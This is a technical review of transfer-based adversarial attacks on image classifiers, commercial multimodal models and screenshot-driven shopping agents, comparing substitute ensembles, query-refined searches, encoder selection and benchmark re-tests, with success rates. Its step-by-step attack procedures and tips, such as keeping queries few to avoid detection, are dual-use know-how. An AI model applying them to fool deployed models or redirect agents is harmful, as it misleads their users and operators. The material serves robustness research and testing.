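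Miller and Vosoughi give two explanations. The gradients of undertrained models were more similar to those of other models, and their loss surface curved less, so the attack was less likely to get stuck at a peak that exists only on the substitute. Gradient similarity, curvature and the type of substitute together accounted for 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy under attack. Gradient similarity alone did not explain transfer, since it often stayed high in later epochs while transfer got worse.

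The effect was weaker on ImageNet and depended on the architecture. Stopping training early made DenseNet-121 a much better substitute, lowering GoogLeNet's accuracy under attack from 30.7% to 18.2%. With ResNet-18, it lowered that accuracy from 24.1% to 18.3%. Stopping early did not improve MobileNetV2 or models adversarially trained to resist iterative attacks. MobileNetV2 was also the only architecture whose loss surface was not flattest at the best epoch.

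### What variants of one architecture cannot supply

Variants and checkpoints of a network share its design, so they also miss whatever that design makes the network miss. Tramèr and colleagues' artificial digits were an extreme case, where no number of linear substitutes could reveal a quadratic model's weakness. The divide between convolutional networks and transformers is less absolute but still large.

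Yang and colleagues tested this by adding a fourth model to a pool of three convolutional substitutes (ResNet-101, DenseNet-161 and VGG-11). The first two targets in the table are convolutional and the last two are transformers.

| Added model | MobileNetV2 | DPN-131 | DeiT-B | PiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 94.7% | 58.8% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 97.2% | 97.5% | 63.7% | 69.9% |
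| DenseNet-201 (convolutional) | 96.9% | 97.3% | 66.9% | 73.8% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 97.1% | 95.9% | 84.4% | 77.9% |
| CaiT-S (transformer) | 96.8% | 96.1% | 93.8% | 84.0% |

Adding another convolutional network to the substitutes gained 5 to 8 points against the transformer DeiT-B, while adding a transformer gained 26 to 35. The largest gain, from CaiT, may be partly because its design builds on DeiT's. Adding a transformer also did not weaken the attack against the convolutional targets.

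Using different convolutional designs can partly make up for having no transformer among the substitutes. With the momentum attack, a budget of 16 and ten steps, examples made with the 40 ResNet-18 checkpoints fooled the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B 46.2% and 45.6% of the time. Examples made with Yang and colleagues' twenty convolutional networks, from eight families, fooled them 85.5% and 87.4% of the time. Drawing only four of the twenty at each step still gave success rates of 77.3% and 78.6%, and used about a tenth as many gradients as the 40 checkpoints.

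Adding a second architecture helps only some attacks. When Li, He and colleagues combined the checkpoints of ResNet-18 with those of a small transformer, the success rate rose against both convolutional and transformer targets. When they combined LGV copies of the same two networks, the success rate fell from 85.2% to 71.8% against convolutional targets and did not improve against transformers.

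## What a few queries to the target add

An attacker who can send the target several images and see its answers might be able to make up for having fewer substitute models. How much this helps depends on how many queries it takes. Three queries per image could pass for ordinary use, but thousands take time and money, and a service that monitors its query history can easily spot a long run of nearly identical images.

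### Searching over the weights of a fixed ensemble

A query attack that works directly on the pixels has about 150,000 values to adjust, and it can take millions of queries to produce a chosen label. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, cut the search down to one number per substitute. Their method, BASES, keeps the ensemble fixed and changes only how much each model counts. With weights $w_1, \dots, w_T$ that add up to 1, the ensemble gives the perturbation

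$$r(w) = \arg\min_{\|r\| \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i\, L\big(f_i(x+r), t\big)$$

The attacker wants the weights for which $r(w)$ has the lowest loss on the target. They can find $r(w)$ with gradients, since they hold all the substitutes, but they can only learn the target's loss by querying it. So one search runs inside the other:

1. Starting with equal weights, run ten gradient steps against the weighted ensemble and send the image to the target. Stop if the target returns the chosen label.
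2. Otherwise pick one substitute and make two new sets of weights, one with that substitute's weight raised by 0.005 and one with it lowered by 0.005. Rescale each set to add up to 1, craft an image for each and send both.
3. Keep the weights whose image had the lower loss on the target, and repeat from step 2 with another substitute.

The attack needs the target's numerical scores, because labels alone don't show which of two failed images came closer. Cai and colleagues weight the losses. In their targeted tests, this worked at least as well as weighting logits or probabilities, which fits the earlier reasoning that averaging losses suits targeted attacks.

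The main test used 1,000 images, a budget of 16, twenty substitutes and at most 50 queries per image. Targeted attacks had a success rate of 95.9% on VGG-19, with an average of 3.0 queries, and more than 99% on DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, with an average of 1.8. The best earlier methods needed 70 to 101 queries for success rates of 85% to 95%. Attacks on Google Cloud Vision, at a budget of 12, changed the top label for 91 of 100 images after an average of 2.9 queries.

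Queries could add little to untargeted attacks on the three known models, because with equal weights the first image already succeeded more than 94% of the time. In targeted attacks, the first image succeeded 54% of the time on VGG-19 and 75.5% on DenseNet-121.

Cai and colleagues also tried smaller ensembles, on 100 images. With ten substitutes, targeted attacks on DenseNet-121 reached 98% success, compared with 75.5% for twenty substitutes and a single query. In this case, more queries more than made up for having half as many models. Four substitutes did noticeably worse against all three targets, although queries helped there too.

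However, the ensembles also differed in which architectures they included. The set of four had a relative of VGG-19 but no relative of DenseNet-121 or ResNeXt-50, whose first relatives were among the next six models. Crafting one image took 2.4 seconds with four models, 9.6 seconds with ten and 18 seconds with twenty.

### Better weights or more attempts

Better weights probably don't explain these results. On DenseNet-121, the overall average was 1.8 queries, so the images that failed at first needed only about four queries each in total. Each change of weight takes two queries, so for these images the attack typically changed one or two of the twenty weights, from 0.05 to roughly 0.055 or 0.045. Such small changes hardly identify which substitutes resemble the target.

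The extra queries may also have helped by giving the attack more gradient steps. The published pseudocode appears to carry the perturbation over from one query to the next, so each new query would follow ten more steps. Targeted attacks benefit from many steps, and Zhao and colleagues ran theirs for 300. If the perturbation does carry over, the equal-weight result after ten steps is a weak baseline, and part of the later gain comes from optimising for longer.

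Another experiment by Cai and colleagues supports this. To attack models that return only a label, they ran BASES against VGG-19 as a stand-in and saved every image it produced. They then sent these images, in the same order, to each of six other models until an image succeeded. They never adjusted the weights based on the six models' responses, but the targeted success rate still reached nearly 100% on five of them. On the sixth, a large vision transformer, it rose from 18% with the first image to 63%. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on feedback from the model under attack, except for learning when to stop.

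As a control, Cai and colleagues started with an equal-weight ensemble and switched to a pixel search called Square Attack whenever the first image failed. With up to 500 queries, this raised success on DenseNet-121 only from 75.5% to 83.8%. The ensemble was clearly a better guide than a search over pixels, but this doesn't show that adjusting its weights mattered. The natural control for that would be an equal-weight ensemble with the same number of steps and attempts.

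### One to five substitutes in a query attack

Substitutes can also guide a much longer search. The Boundary Attack, which needs only the target's labels, starts from an image that the target already gives the chosen label, such as a photograph of that class. It then moves the image step by step towards the original while keeping that label, so progress is measured by how small the perturbation becomes.

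The original version tries random directions. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, took the directions from substitutes instead. At each step, their attack draws one substitute $g$ at random, draws a random weight between $-1$ and 1 for each of its $C$ logits, and follows the gradient of the weighted sum:

$$v = \frac{\nabla_x \big(u^\top g(x)\big)}{\big\|\nabla_x \big(u^\top g(x)\big)\big\|_2}, \qquad u \sim U[-1, 1]^C$$

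These directions change the substitute's outputs a lot, and many of them also change the target's.

To vary the number of substitutes, Tashiro and colleagues trained five ResNet-18s on 100 ImageNet classes, none of which appeared in the test images. The target was a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 classes. The table gives the median $L_2$ length of the targeted perturbation over 300 images, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The last column compares each result after 10,000 queries with the row above.

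| Substitutes | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | Reduction from the added model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.94 | 41.88 | 27.05 | – |
| 1 | 47.86 | 25.30 | 20.46 | 6.59 (24%) |
| 2 | 43.45 | 19.30 | 13.78 | 6.68 (33%) |
| 3 | 41.63 | 16.91 | 11.14 | 2.64 (19%) |
| 4 | 41.65 | 14.86 | 9.64 | 1.50 (13%) |
| 5 | 41.67 | 13.72 | 8.39 | 1.25 (13%) |

The second substitute helped as much as the first, but the gains shrank quickly after that. The proportional gains shrank less. Going from one model to two cut the perturbation by 33%, and going from two to four cut it by 30%. Five models are too few to show where the reductions would stop.

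The gain may come partly from having more directions to try. At any given image, a substitute with 100 logits provides directions from a space of at most 100 dimensions, and a second model of the same design adds up to 100 more. The attack benefits when the substitutes provide different directions, because it can use queries to the target to discard the bad ones.

Extra substitutes helped only when the attack had enough queries to exploit them. After 1,000 queries, the fourth and fifth substitutes made no difference. Five substitutes did as well after 5,000 queries as two did after 10,000, so adding three models halved the number of queries but still left thousands per image. The untargeted results were less regular, with medians of 1.66, 1.35, 1.14, 1.21 and 0.98 for one to five substitutes after 10,000 queries.

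Choosing better substitutes reduced the perturbation more than adding substitutes did. A single ResNet-34 trained on all of ImageNet brought the targeted perturbation down to 7.89, lower than the five ResNet-18s achieved together. Four public models of different designs reached 3.76, compared with 9.64 for four ResNet-18s. These models had the advantage of training on the tested classes, so their design is not the only difference.

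Even with queries to the target, adding more models did not always help. A score-based version of the attack used an average of 3,381 queries per targeted attack with ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 as substitutes. Adding VGG-19 and MobileNetV2, which were both much less effective on their own, raised the average to 3,502. The attack drew all four models equally often, so it used the weaker pair half the time.

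### Retraining one substitute on the target's answers

Feedback can also improve the substitute itself, as in Papernot's attack on the digit classifiers. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, do this separately for every image they attack:

1. From 10,000 random images, select the 299 closest to the image under attack. Ask the target to label these and the image itself.
2. Train a ResNet-18 on the 300 answers.
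3. Find an adversarial example for the ResNet-18 and send it to the target. If it fails, add it to the training set with the target's answer.
4. Narrow the search to a small region around the failed example, retrain and try again. The radius of the new region is 0.99 times the distance between the last two examples.

They prove that this must fool the target within a fixed number of rounds. The proof makes three assumptions. First, the substitute always learns the target's answers, with a confidence margin $m$ (half the gap between its highest output and the next must be larger than $m$). Second, its outputs can't change too fast, so that changing every pixel by at most $\rho$ changes no output by more than $\gamma\rho$. Third, the attack on the substitute succeeds in every round. If the first search region has radius $\delta$ and each round shrinks the radius by a factor $c$, the target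 must have erred after $n$ rounds, where

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(\delta\gamma/m)}{\ln(1/c)}$$

By then, two successive examples are so close together that the substitute must give them the same label, which is the one it learned from the target for the earlier example. If that label were correct, the substitute would also label the new example correctly, and the attack on the substitute would have failed. The third assumption rules this out, so the target must have misclassified the earlier example.

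The guarantee depends mainly on the third assumption. Suppose the target has no adversarial example in the region, for instance because it gives every image the same label. The attack on a faithful substitute must then eventually fail, and the guarantee no longer applies. The proof therefore shows only that either the target errs or the attack on the substitute fails. An attacker can notice this failure but can't rule it out beforehand.

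The formula may also require an impractical number of rounds. If $\delta\gamma/m$ were 100, it would require 459 rounds at $c = 0.99$. The main experiments capped queries at 500 per image and used the first 300 for labels. The implementation tries ten examples per round, so the remaining 200 queries would allow about twenty rounds.

Contract and Conquer fooled a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on all 100 ImageNet images tested, whether or not the target revealed its scores. Square Attack, with the same cap and access to the scores, fooled the transformer on only 26%. Contract and Conquer used an average of about 490 queries per image, although it used some of these to find smaller perturbations after it had succeeded.

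This doesn't show that an ensemble is unnecessary once the attacker can send queries. The attacks were untargeted, and Chistyakova and Pautov did not compare them with any ensemble attack. The largest change to a pixel averaged 0.12 to 0.17 of the brightness range, depending on the target and whether it returned scores, or about two to two and a half times the usual budget of 16 out of 255. Some of these averages exceed the stated radius of the first search region, 0.125, so either the examples left the region that the proof covers or the paper measures the pixel changes and the radius on different scales.

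BASES used perturbations within the usual budget, and its untargeted attacks succeeded at least 99.8% of the time with an average of 1.2 queries. It attacked other models, and it had twenty public substitutes, including relatives of its targets. Contract and Conquer is therefore more relevant to an attacker who has no suitable public models. They can use one small architecture as the substitute, even against a transformer, if they can make hundreds of queries and repeat the training for every image. Papernot used 6,400 queries to train a substitute, but that substitute could attack any number of images.

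### The 2025 re-test of ensemble attacks

Until 2025, the case for refining an ensemble with queries rested mostly on each method's own tests. Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *TransferBench*, re-tested such methods under common conditions. The benchmark covers 15 attacks and 11 target models in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. (The project's website gives 16 settings.) The settings are of three kinds:

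| Kind of setting | Substitutes and target |
|---|---|
| Homogeneous | The substitutes are similar to the target |
| Heterogeneous | The substitutes come from other model families |
| Robust | The target has a defence against adversarial examples |

Brau and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for ignoring the effect of the choice of substitutes, testing on weak targets, and not checking whether refinement by queries was needed. Of the eight earlier methods they list, six used three or four substitutes, one used ten and BASES used twenty. A method's higher published success rate could therefore come from its larger pool of substitutes rather than from a better search.

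The first criticism applies to BASES. Its twenty substitutes included two VGGs when the target was VGG-19, two DenseNets when it was DenseNet-121 and a ResNeXt when it was ResNeXt-50. In the re-test, success depended mostly on the pool of substitutes. Attacks transferred well from similar substitutes and much worse from those in other families. With mismatched substitutes, the existing methods did worse than simple baselines.

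The abstract of *TransferBench* reports that refining the attack with queries brought "little to no benefit". The poster by Brau and colleagues makes the stronger claim that refinement never improved on a plain average of the substitutes. An attacker did better by querying the target only to check for success, without updating the weights.

The 2022 experiments lacked this control, but it fits signs in them that repeated attempts mattered more than better weights. Repeated attempts alone can help a lot. If each attempt on VGG-19 had an independent 54% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 95.5% of the time, about as often as BASES did within 50 queries. Successive attempts on one image are not independent, so the real gain from repetition would be smaller.

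So queries can still be worth sending, but an attacker who can send only a few should use them to test finished images. This requires only the target's label, whereas BASES needs its scores. The finding concerns ensemble attacks that are said to succeed with few queries, so it doesn't contradict the results of Tashiro and colleagues, whose attack sends thousands of queries and uses each answer to accept or reject a step.

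The existing methods also struggled against targets with defences, and Brau and colleagues call attacking such models an open problem. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) argue in *RobustBlack* that researchers have mostly tested black-box attacks on weak defences and that the conclusions from those tests don't hold against stronger ones.

In 2020, Tashiro and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network with a score-based query attack. Without a substitute, the attack succeeded 89% of the time and needed 2,824 queries on average. Guiding it with an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered success to 80% and raised the average to 4,337 queries. An adversarially trained substitute raised success to 98% and reduced the average to 1,066 queries. Using both substitutes also gave 98% success, with an average of 1,304 queries.

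## Attacks on commercial multimodal models

GPT, Claude, Gemini and other multimodal models describe images in sentences, whereas ImageNet classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels. Attackers usually try to make a multimodal model describe one image as if it were another. They need substitute models because the companies don't publish their models' parameters or gradients.

### Why a public encoder can stand in for a closed model

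A multimodal model uses an image encoder to convert an image into numbers, called an embedding, that its language model can use. CLIP is a family of public encoders trained on images from the web and their captions. Training moved each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. Photographs of similar things therefore have similar embeddings, even if their pixels differ. A closed model that describes images well must represent them in a roughly similar way.

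The attacker picks a target image $x_{\text{tar}}$ and changes the original so that its embedding moves towards the target's. With $T$ encoders $f_1, \dots, f_T$, the goal is

$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \cos\big(f_i(x+r),\, f_i(x_{\text{tar}})\big)$$

This is a targeted attack, but the target is the content of a picture and not a label.

Liu and colleagues (2024) first used their ImageNet classifiers as substitutes to attack three open multimodal models. The multimodal models were harder to fool than classifiers, and attack success varied widely with the model and the label, so the researchers switched to CLIP encoders.

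### The twelve-encoder test

The attack used twelve CLIP encoders together as substitutes, while earlier work had typically used fewer than four. The nine targets were models from 2024, which newer ones have since replaced. As with classifiers, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of substitutes. The table shows how often two of the targets mentioned the attacker's chosen object when describing the image.

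| Target object | GPT-4o, ε = 8 | GPT-4o, ε = 16 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ε = 8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58% | 99% | 56% | 91% |
| Bird | 56% | 97% | 38% | 80% |
| Ship | 57% | 91% | 41% | 79% |
| Deer | 40% | 89% | 37% | 74% |
| Car | 22% | 52% | 18% | 42% |

The paper's headline success rate on GPT-4o is over 90%. The average over all five objects is 86% at the larger budget and 47% at the smaller one. At the larger budget, the average reaches 94% only if "car" is left out.

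The measure is also lenient, because a description counts as a success if it mentions the object at all. Liu and colleagues use a stricter measure that also rejects images the judge (another language model) rates as badly distorted. They report results on this measure only for the smaller budget, where success was above 30% for most objects.

"Car" was the hardest object for all nine targets, with success rates of 42% to 55% at the larger budget, but it was about as easy as "ship" when both the substitutes and the targets were ImageNet classifiers. The encoder attack aims at a particular photograph, so a different photograph of a car might have worked better. The targets may also have written "truck" or "vehicle", which the judge might not have accepted.

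### Choosing four encoders

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, looked for a small set of encoders that work well together. (They are a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who tested the logit loss in 2020.) They chose from about ten, including CLIP encoders, BLIP-2 and several versions of DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. They found that the choice of encoders mattered even when the attack just averaged them.

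Patch size was important. These encoders are vision transformers, which process an image as square patches that are 14, 16 or 32 pixels wide, depending on the encoder. Shifting the image by a few pixels changes what falls into each patch, which changes the gradient. When two crops of an image shared less than 80% of their combined area, their gradients in the shared part had a cosine similarity below 0.1. A convolutional ResNet-50 was much less sensitive to shifts. A perturbation fitted to one patch grid may therefore have little effect on an encoder with a different grid.

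To test this, the researchers attacked one encoder at a time and measured how well each attack transferred to the other encoders' embeddings. Attacks on encoders with smaller patches transferred poorly to those with 32-pixel patches, with scores of 0.21 to 0.39, compared with 0.49 and 0.58 between the two 32-pixel encoders. But attacks on the 32-pixel encoders transferred to the 16-pixel ones about as well as attacks between the two 16-pixel encoders did.

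They then tested pairs of encoders with equal patch sizes on three commercial models, using 100 pairs of original and target images.

| Substitutes | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| Two CLIP, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |
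| Four CLIP: one 14, one 16, two 32 | 99% | 67% | 97% |

The first three pairs each fooled Claude 3.7 on very few images, while the 32-pixel pair fooled it on 70%. Claude 3.7 may itself use large patches, though its design is not public. Using four encoders instead of this pair brought no clear gain on Claude 3.7 but greatly improved the attack on the other two models. The larger set therefore mainly helps an attacker who doesn't know which encoders suit the target.

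The choice of the other two encoders mattered less. Across six sets of four encoders, all containing the 32-pixel pair, attacks succeeded on 97% to 99% of images for GPT-4o, 59% to 73% for Claude and 90% to 97% for Gemini.

These rates are biased in favor of the selected set, because the researchers chose it for its success on these same three models. Their later tests on newer models are fairer. With 1,000 image pairs, the attack using the four encoders succeeded 53% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 61% on GPT-6 Luna. No earlier attack exceeded 36% on any of the three. The four-encoder attack succeeded much more often on Grok 4.7 (97%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (88%).

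### More encoders or a better attack

The new attack, M-Attack-V2, uses a different set of encoders. It also averages gradients over several random crops of the image and adds a few pictures similar to the target image. To separate the effect of the attack from that of the encoders, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also ran it with the substitute models of a rival method, MPCAttack.

| Attack | Substitutes | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
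|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPCAttack | Its own five | 48% | 38% | 49% |
| M-Attack-V2 | The same five | 74% | 62% | 81% |
| M-Attack-V2 | The selected four | 60% | 61% | 76% |
| M-Attack-V2 | The selected four and two others | 73% | 75% | 83% |

The better attack raised the success rate by 24 to 32 percentage points with the same five substitutes. Adding two models from outside the CLIP family (DINOv2 and a small multimodal model) to the selected four raised it by 7 to 14 points. That smaller gain is uncertain because results on 100 image pairs vary a lot. In another test with apparently the same settings, attacks using the selected four succeeded on 58% of images for Luna instead of 76%, and on 68% for Astra instead of 60%.

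Averaging over crops resembles averaging over substitutes. Zhao and colleagues bound the variance of a gradient averaged over $K$ crops by the formula given earlier for substitutes with correlated errors, with crops in place of substitutes. They interpret the part that averaging can't remove as a useful direction shared by the crops, but the correlation $\rho$ in that formula is between deviations from the mean gradient, so any shared direction has already been subtracted. If the crops are drawn independently, these deviations are uncorrelated and the variance falls as $1/K$. An attacker can therefore use as many independent crops as they can process, whereas public models are not independent. But averaging over crops removes only the noise that comes from cropping, and anything peculiar to the encoder affects every crop and remains in the average. Raising the number of crops from 5 to 40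 increased success from 62% to 70% on GPT-6 Astra and from 60% to 70% on GPT-6.1 Sol.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that an attack using three encoders can succeed more often than an earlier three-encoder attack did. The researchers compared their own method, O-Attack, with six rivals, using the same budget of 16, images and judge for all seven. The table averages success over GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5.

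| Attack | Number of substitutes | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| COA | 1 | 0.7% |
| AnyAttack | 3 | 2.1% |
| M-Attack | 3 | 39.7% |
| FOA-Attack | 3 | 46.2% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 | 69.2% |
| MPCAttack | 5 | 69.7% |
| O-Attack | 1 | 60.0% |
| O-Attack | 2 | 70.3% or 74.9%, depending on the pair |
| O-Attack | 3 | 81.4% |
| O-Attack | 4 | 82.2% |

(One of the paper's tables credits MPCAttack with six substitutes, but its lists name five, as do Zhao and colleagues.)

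M-Attack, FOA-Attack and O-Attack used the same three CLIP encoders, so the encoders can't explain why O-Attack succeeded about twice as often as M-Attack. O-Attack with one encoder also beat FOA-Attack with three.

Unlike the earlier attacks, O-Attack matches the target image in several late layers of each encoder, not just the last. It also uses captions of both images, randomly switches off some internal values at each step, and penalises perturbations that work much better on some encoders or crops than on others. Average success was 71.2% without the random switching and 64.2% without the captions.

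O-Attack uses only three separately trained encoders, but the random switching gives it a slightly different version of each one at every step, so a count of three understates how many variants it uses. The ghost networks of Li, Bai and colleagues similarly get many variants from one trained model.

Adding a second and a third encoder each helped, but the fourth added only 0.8 points. The fourth has the same design as one of the first three but different training data, so it may have contributed little new. The gain is also too small to interpret. All six rates with four encoders are whole percentages, which suggests this test used about 100 images per model, not the 1,000 of the main comparison.

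O-Attack took about 245 seconds per image, less than FOA-Attack or M-Attack-V2 but more than MPCAttack, which took 79. A faster version of O-Attack that used fewer crops took 86 seconds and had a success rate of 71.7%, two percentage points higher than MPCAttack's. Given similar time, the two attacks had about the same success rate, though O-Attack used three substitutes and MPCAttack used five.

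The 81.4% also depends on the choice of targets. The average success rate was 77.1% across all ten models that Nie and colleagues call frontier commercial models, and the lowest was 62.3%, on MiMo V2.5. In a second group of 14 models, the success rate on Seed 2.0 was only 49.2%.

### How the measure changes the result

Both 2026 papers use a language model as a judge, which compares the target model's description of the altered image with its description of the target image and gives a score from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues count any score above 0.3 as a success, while Nie and colleagues require more than 0.5. On the scale Nie and colleagues gave their judge, 0.3 to 0.5 means that two descriptions share a general theme but differ in content, so the lower threshold would count such a pair as a success.

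Zhao and colleagues report rates of 85% for M-Attack and 31% for AnyAttack on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Nie and colleagues report 42.8% and 1.4% for the same attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newer Claude may be easier to fool, but the rates can't be compared directly because the two papers used different thresholds and took their target images from different collections.

Results for older and newer targets are also harder to compare when the judge changes. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, M-Attack succeeded on 93% to 98% of images against GPT-5, depending on the reasoning effort, but on only 40% against GPT-6 Astra. GPT-4o judged GPT-5's answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol judged Astra's. The drop is large enough that Astra is probably harder to attack, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

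Even on the same answers, the measure makes a large difference. Zhao and colleagues also checked whether descriptions contained keywords that people had chosen for each target image. With M-Attack-V2 and its four encoders, the results were:

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score above 0.3 | 60% | 97% |
| At least half of the keywords | 50% | 88% |
| All of the keywords | 20% | 48% |

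Many successful attacks produce a mixture of the two images. In one example from Nie and colleagues, the original image showed a motorboat and the target showed sheep in a field. GPT-5.4 described three sheep looking out of a trailer attached to a vehicle. This would count as a complete success if the only criterion were whether the description mentions sheep.

As with classifiers, an attacker who only wants wrong answers has less reason to improve the ensemble or the attack than one who wants a particular output. Nie and colleagues asked the six models questions about what the original images showed. Average accuracy was 60.7% on unaltered images, 29.3% after M-Attack and 16.1% after O-Attack. M-Attack thus caused about 70% of the loss of accuracy that O-Attack did, although it produced the target description only half as often.

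The perturbation budget also affects success. O-Attack's average success rate fell from 81.4% at a budget of 16 to 67.3% at 12 and 47.7% at 8, though at 8 it still did slightly better than FOA-Attack at 16. People can sometimes notice the changes at the usual budget of 16. When Zhao and colleagues asked participants to look for altered images, the participants identified 42% of those made with M-Attack-V2 at a budget of 16 and 27% at a budget of 8. They rarely mistook an unaltered image for an altered one.

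### Where transfer failed

These successful attacks changed models' descriptions of images. Other aims, such as jailbreaking, can be much harder to transfer. Nie and colleagues cite *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2025) as evidence that attacks often lose much of their effect on models they were not made on. A jailbreak has to make the model comply with a request it should refuse, which depends on the language model as well as the encoder. Two models may therefore give the same description of a picture without being vulnerable to the same jailbreak.

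Software agents that operate a computer from screenshots are another difficult case. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) consider a seller who wants a shopping agent to pick their product from five on a page. The seller can change the pixel values of only their own product photo, by at most 8, and cannot control its position or the photos beside it. Seip and Hein tested several open models, including Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V, Kimi-VL and EvoCUA, with three formats for the agent's answers.

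With an unaltered photo, Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V, Kimi-VL and EvoCUA picked the product 17% to 23% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Seip and Hein ran two black-box attacks for comparison, and under these the first three models picked the product 12% to 24% of the time. Their own attack, which uses a model's parameters to draw its attention to the photo, reached 78% to 99% on those three models and 64% to 75% on EvoCUA.

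The altered photo filled only part of the screenshot, and one of the two black-box attacks had a smaller pixel budget than most tests on image descriptions. Both attacks had to change an agent's choice between products, which may require more than changing what one picture appears to show. High success at making a model misdescribe a whole image therefore doesn't imply similar success against an agent.

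Seip and Hein's attack transferred to fine-tuned versions of the models it was made on. Companies build agents from open models like these, so an attacker who knows which one a product uses may need only that model as a substitute.

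## How many substitutes a tester needs

A developer testing how exposed a model is to transfer attacks can read its parameters but doesn't know which substitutes attackers will use. The developer is therefore looking for every failure that any of those substitutes could reveal. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (November 2025), Cox and Bunzel argue that no tester can find all of these failures, and they recommend using more than two substitutes, preferably five or more.

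### Whether full coverage is infeasible

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Adversarial examples fill large connected regions, and those that transfer can span about 25 dimensions.
2. The more dimensions two models' regions have, the more likely the regions are to intersect. Many different substitutes could therefore produce attacks that work on the target.
3. Transfer depends on the size of the target's gradients, their alignment with the substitute's gradients and the variability of the substitute's loss. A tester would have to assess these model by model.
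4. A problem about outliers in data is NP-complete, which suggests that nobody can anticipate every attack.
5. Full coverage would require finding every intersection, so it is probably infeasible.

If many models err on the same perturbations, a few substitutes will reveal most of them, so large shared regions don't make testing harder. Full coverage fails because of the weaknesses that models don't share, and Tramèr and colleagues' artificial digits are better evidence of those. A tester has only one target, so the work of assessing models one by one grows in proportion to the number of substitutes and isn't a serious obstacle.

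The NP-completeness result comes from *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) and concerns a one-class support vector machine, which separates a set of points from the origin by the widest possible margin. The method may discard a fixed number of points as outliers, and choosing which ones to discard is the hard part. NP-complete problems have no known fast general solution.

This problem arises when someone has poisoned the training data, whereas a transfer attack changes the input to a finished model. To apply the result to coverage testing, Cox and Bunzel would have to show that a fast method for coverage testing would solve the outlier problem. They don't, and a resemblance between the two problems is not enough, because similar problems can differ in difficulty. Finding the shortest route through a network is easy, for example, but finding the longest route that never repeats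 a stop is NP-hard.

Even with such a proof, the theorem would be weak evidence about ordinary cases, because its hard examples are specially constructed from logical formulas. It also rules out only a fast method that can get arbitrarily close to the optimum, so fast methods for cruder approximations may still exist.

The infeasibility claim is still right, but for a simpler reason. Nobody can list every model an attacker might train. A tester therefore can't be certain, but can still make a useful estimate from a sample, as a pollster does without questioning every voter. So the infeasibility of testing every model doesn't justify Cox and Bunzel's doubt about even "adequate" coverage.

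### A score for how alike two networks are

Since they can't map the vulnerable regions, Cox and Bunzel choose substitutes by Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks respond to the same images. To compare a layer of one network with a layer of another, one runs $n$ images through both and subtracts each unit's average response. Let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of the first layer's responses to images $i$ and $j$, and $L_{ij}$ the same for the second layer. In its simplest, linear form, the score is

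$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

It is high when pairs of images that look alike to one network also look alike to the other. Here is an invented example with three tiny networks and four images:

| Network and unit | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, only unit | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| B, first unit | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
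| B, second unit | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| C, only unit | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Network A separates animals from vehicles, C separates small things from large ones, and B does both. For A and B, the sum in the numerator is 16 and the sums of squares are 16 and 32, so the CKA is $16/\sqrt{16 \times 32}$, or 0.71. For A and C, the CKA is 0.

CKA measures how networks' responses differ between images, but transfer depends on how those responses change when someone alters the pixels of one image. Two networks could respond identically to all four images, which would give a CKA score of 1, and still have unrelated gradients. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether CKA predicts transfer.

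### The proposal and the evidence for it

Cox and Bunzel recommend testing with at least one substitute whose CKA with the target is 0.55 or more and at least one whose CKA is 0.35 or less. With more than two substitutes, the tester would estimate the risk by regression. Their reason for using five is that more substitutes give "greater statistical significance" and may cover more regions. They run no experiment to show that five suffice, or that mixing high and low CKA finds more failures than choosing substitutes at random.

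Five is a small sample, however. If a tester drew five substitutes at random from the models that attackers use, and attacks from all five failed, the share of those models whose attacks would succeed could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/5}$, or about 45%, at 95% confidence. This bound assumes random sampling, so it doesn't apply to five substitutes that the tester chose deliberately.

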